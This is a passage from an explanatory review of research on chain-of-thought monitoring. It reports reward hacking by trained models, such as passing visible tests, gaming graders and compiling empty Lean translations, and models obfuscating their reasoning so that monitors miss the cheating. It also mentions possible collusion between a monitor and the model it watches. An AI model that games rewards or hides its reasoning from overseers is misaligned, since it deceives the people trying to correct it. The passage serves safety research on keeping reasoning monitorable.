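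The other leading developers publish less comparable evidence. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. It describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of past models but still legible and informative.

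### What happens when training rewards the reasoning

If a monitor can spot cheating in a chain of thought, an obvious next step is to penalise the policy for any cheating the monitor spots. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the first clear evidence that such a penalty can suppress the visible signs of cheating faster than the cheating itself, as Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise it in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*.

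A calculation with invented rewards shows why. Suppose a cheat earns 1, and the monitor deducts 0.6 if the reasoning reveals it. An honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 on average. Open cheating now earns 0.4, which is less than honesty, but cheating that the monitor misses still earns 1, which is more than either. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) describe rewards like these as *in conflict*, because the reward for the outcome favours behaviour that the reward for the reasoning discourages.

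### When reasoning tells a monitor anything

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asked how much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, *O* the output and *Y* the property that concerns the overseer, such as whether the output cheats. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; Z | X) measures how much *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows the prompt. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from the chain of thought, then

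0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

If the mutual information is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, even an ideal monitor gains at most 20 percentage points. The information that the reasoning carries about the whole output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

A chain of thought could let a reader predict a program's layout and variable names without revealing whether the program cheats. The reasoning can therefore be necessary for producing the output and still be useless to a monitor looking for cheating.

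Real monitors do worse than the ideal one because they misunderstand the reasoning or misjudge what counts as cheating. Using a copy of the policy as the monitor in theory prevents the misunderstandings, but not the misjudgments. Davies and Bearman also warn that a monitor might collude with the model it watches.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Anwar and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks that each had a loophole. In the coding task, a program could earn the reward by passing two visible tests without solving the general problem. The mathematics grader accepted either the right answer or any negative number. When the models translated theorems into Lean, the reward required only that the translation compile, even if it had no real content.

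The researchers compared three rewards. The first was for the task alone. The second added a bonus when a monitor judged from the chain of thought that the policy was not cheating. The third kept both and added a reward for informative reasoning. For an output *o* written after reasoning *z*, this extra reward was based on

log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the group],

where π is the policy's own probability of writing the output, and the group contains 16 attempts at the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. Reasoning that would lead equally well to any of the outputs gets zero. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know which outputs cheated.

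| Task | Concealment under task reward alone | With the monitor's approval rewarded | With informative reasoning also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Not reported | Cheating fell for about 400 steps, then returned unseen | The policy stopped cheating |
| Mathematics | Yes | More concealment, with cheating rising more slowly | Cheating never took hold |
| Lean translation | Yes | More concealment, with cheating rising more slowly | Less cheating, but not none |

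Concealment here means the policy cheated while its reasoning looked like a genuine attempt, which made the monitor less accurate. This happened on two tasks even though no reward depended on the reasoning, so a chain of thought can stop being useful evidence without anyone penalising it.

The readability of the reasoning did not indicate whether it was honest. Another model rated the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for readability, and every average was above 3.9. It also rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer. In mathematics, this rating averaged 3.27 when training rewarded the monitor's approval and 3.33 when it also rewarded informative reasoning, although the first policy misled the monitor far more.

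The researchers also encouraged cheating in two of the tasks, by giving examples of cheating programs in one and hints in the other. Their results therefore show what happens once a policy starts to cheat, but not how often one would start without encouragement.

A model might also learn to game the new reward. To test this, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on science questions and told it what the reward measured, using two versions of the prompt. Deliberate gaming remained rare, at about 1% of outputs compared with 0.1% under the ordinary prompt. But the share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% with one prompt and to 26.0% with the other. The model adapted to the reward, even though the average information score rose only modestly.

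### A perfect score from a monitor

Zhou and Tao tested whether a developer can tell from a monitor's score that training has worked. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write programs, with one test visible and others hidden. In six of the runs, they penalized the model using one of two suspicion scores calculated from its reasoning. Both scores had distinguished cheating from honest outputs reasonably well before training.

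At the end of all six runs, the median suspicion score was zero. In three of them, 9–16% of the programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one; in the other three, 88–94% did. Runs with the same score and settings landed in different groups solely because of their random seeds. Only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups, so a median suspicion score of zero could not establish that cheating was rare. The split may differ elsewhere, because there were only three runs for each score and the policy was free to drift far from its starting point.

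### Leaving private reasoning alone

The main reason not to reward private reasoning is its value as evidence. Training a policy to satisfy a monitor that reads this reasoning could destroy the evidence the monitor depends on. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring private reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman give the example of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

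This argument is strongest when a model can't do the task without writing its reasoning down. That condition is becoming harder to meet. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. If a model can cheat without writing down its reasoning, it may leave nothing for a monitor to find.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so a reward for the output reinforces both. The paper proposes a mitigation for each effect. Anwar and colleagues' results under task reward alone are further evidence that reasoning can lose its value for oversight even when the developer never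 grades it.

Developers have struggled even to keep graders from seeing models' private reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did the same in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such incident.

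OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from accidentally grading the reasoning during training, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The grading was accidental rather than a sustained attempt to shape the reasoning, and OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make it less informative.

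### Supervising it

When the reasoning is itself the product, as with a proof or a legal argument, a developer has good reason to reward valid steps. The developer can do this without grading the model's private reasoning, by having the model write its argument separately and showing the checker only the argument. This training improves the argument but doesn't make it a record of how the model reached its answer.

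The argument for also supervising the private working is that it can become uninformative if developers leave it alone. *Lie to Me* cites work in which training for consistency narrowed the gap between the stated and the actual reasoning. The effect of supervision depends on whether it rewards informing the monitor or reassuring it. Anwar and colleagues also tried a reward of +1 when the monitor's verdict matched the truth and −1 when it didn't. Under that rule, a policy that cheats gets more reward by making the cheating visible. But the rule works only where someone already knows which outputs involved cheating, and an overseer who knew that could refuse to reward them. The reward for informative reasoning doesn't require that knowledge, so it is the more useful proposal for tasks that are hard to check.

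Rewarding informative reasoning still depends on there being an honest strategy that satisfies all the rewards at once. In a fourth experiment, Anwar and colleagues removed that option by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while the monitor predicted it would fail. Without the reward for informative reasoning, the monitor rejected almost every chain of thought, and the model still solved nearly 60% of the equations. With that reward, results varied across five runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved almost all the equations. In three, it partly succeeded at both misleading the monitor and solving equations. In the last, where the monitor was instructed not to reject reasoning just for seeming incomplete, the model's reasoning became unintelligible to the monitor and its accuracy collapsed.

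That last run had by far the highest information score, because the score is calculated from how well the policy predicts its own output. Reasoning that only the policy can interpret therefore counts as informative. The researchers suggest using another model's predictions instead, so that private meanings would not raise the score. They have not tested this and expect it to make training harder.
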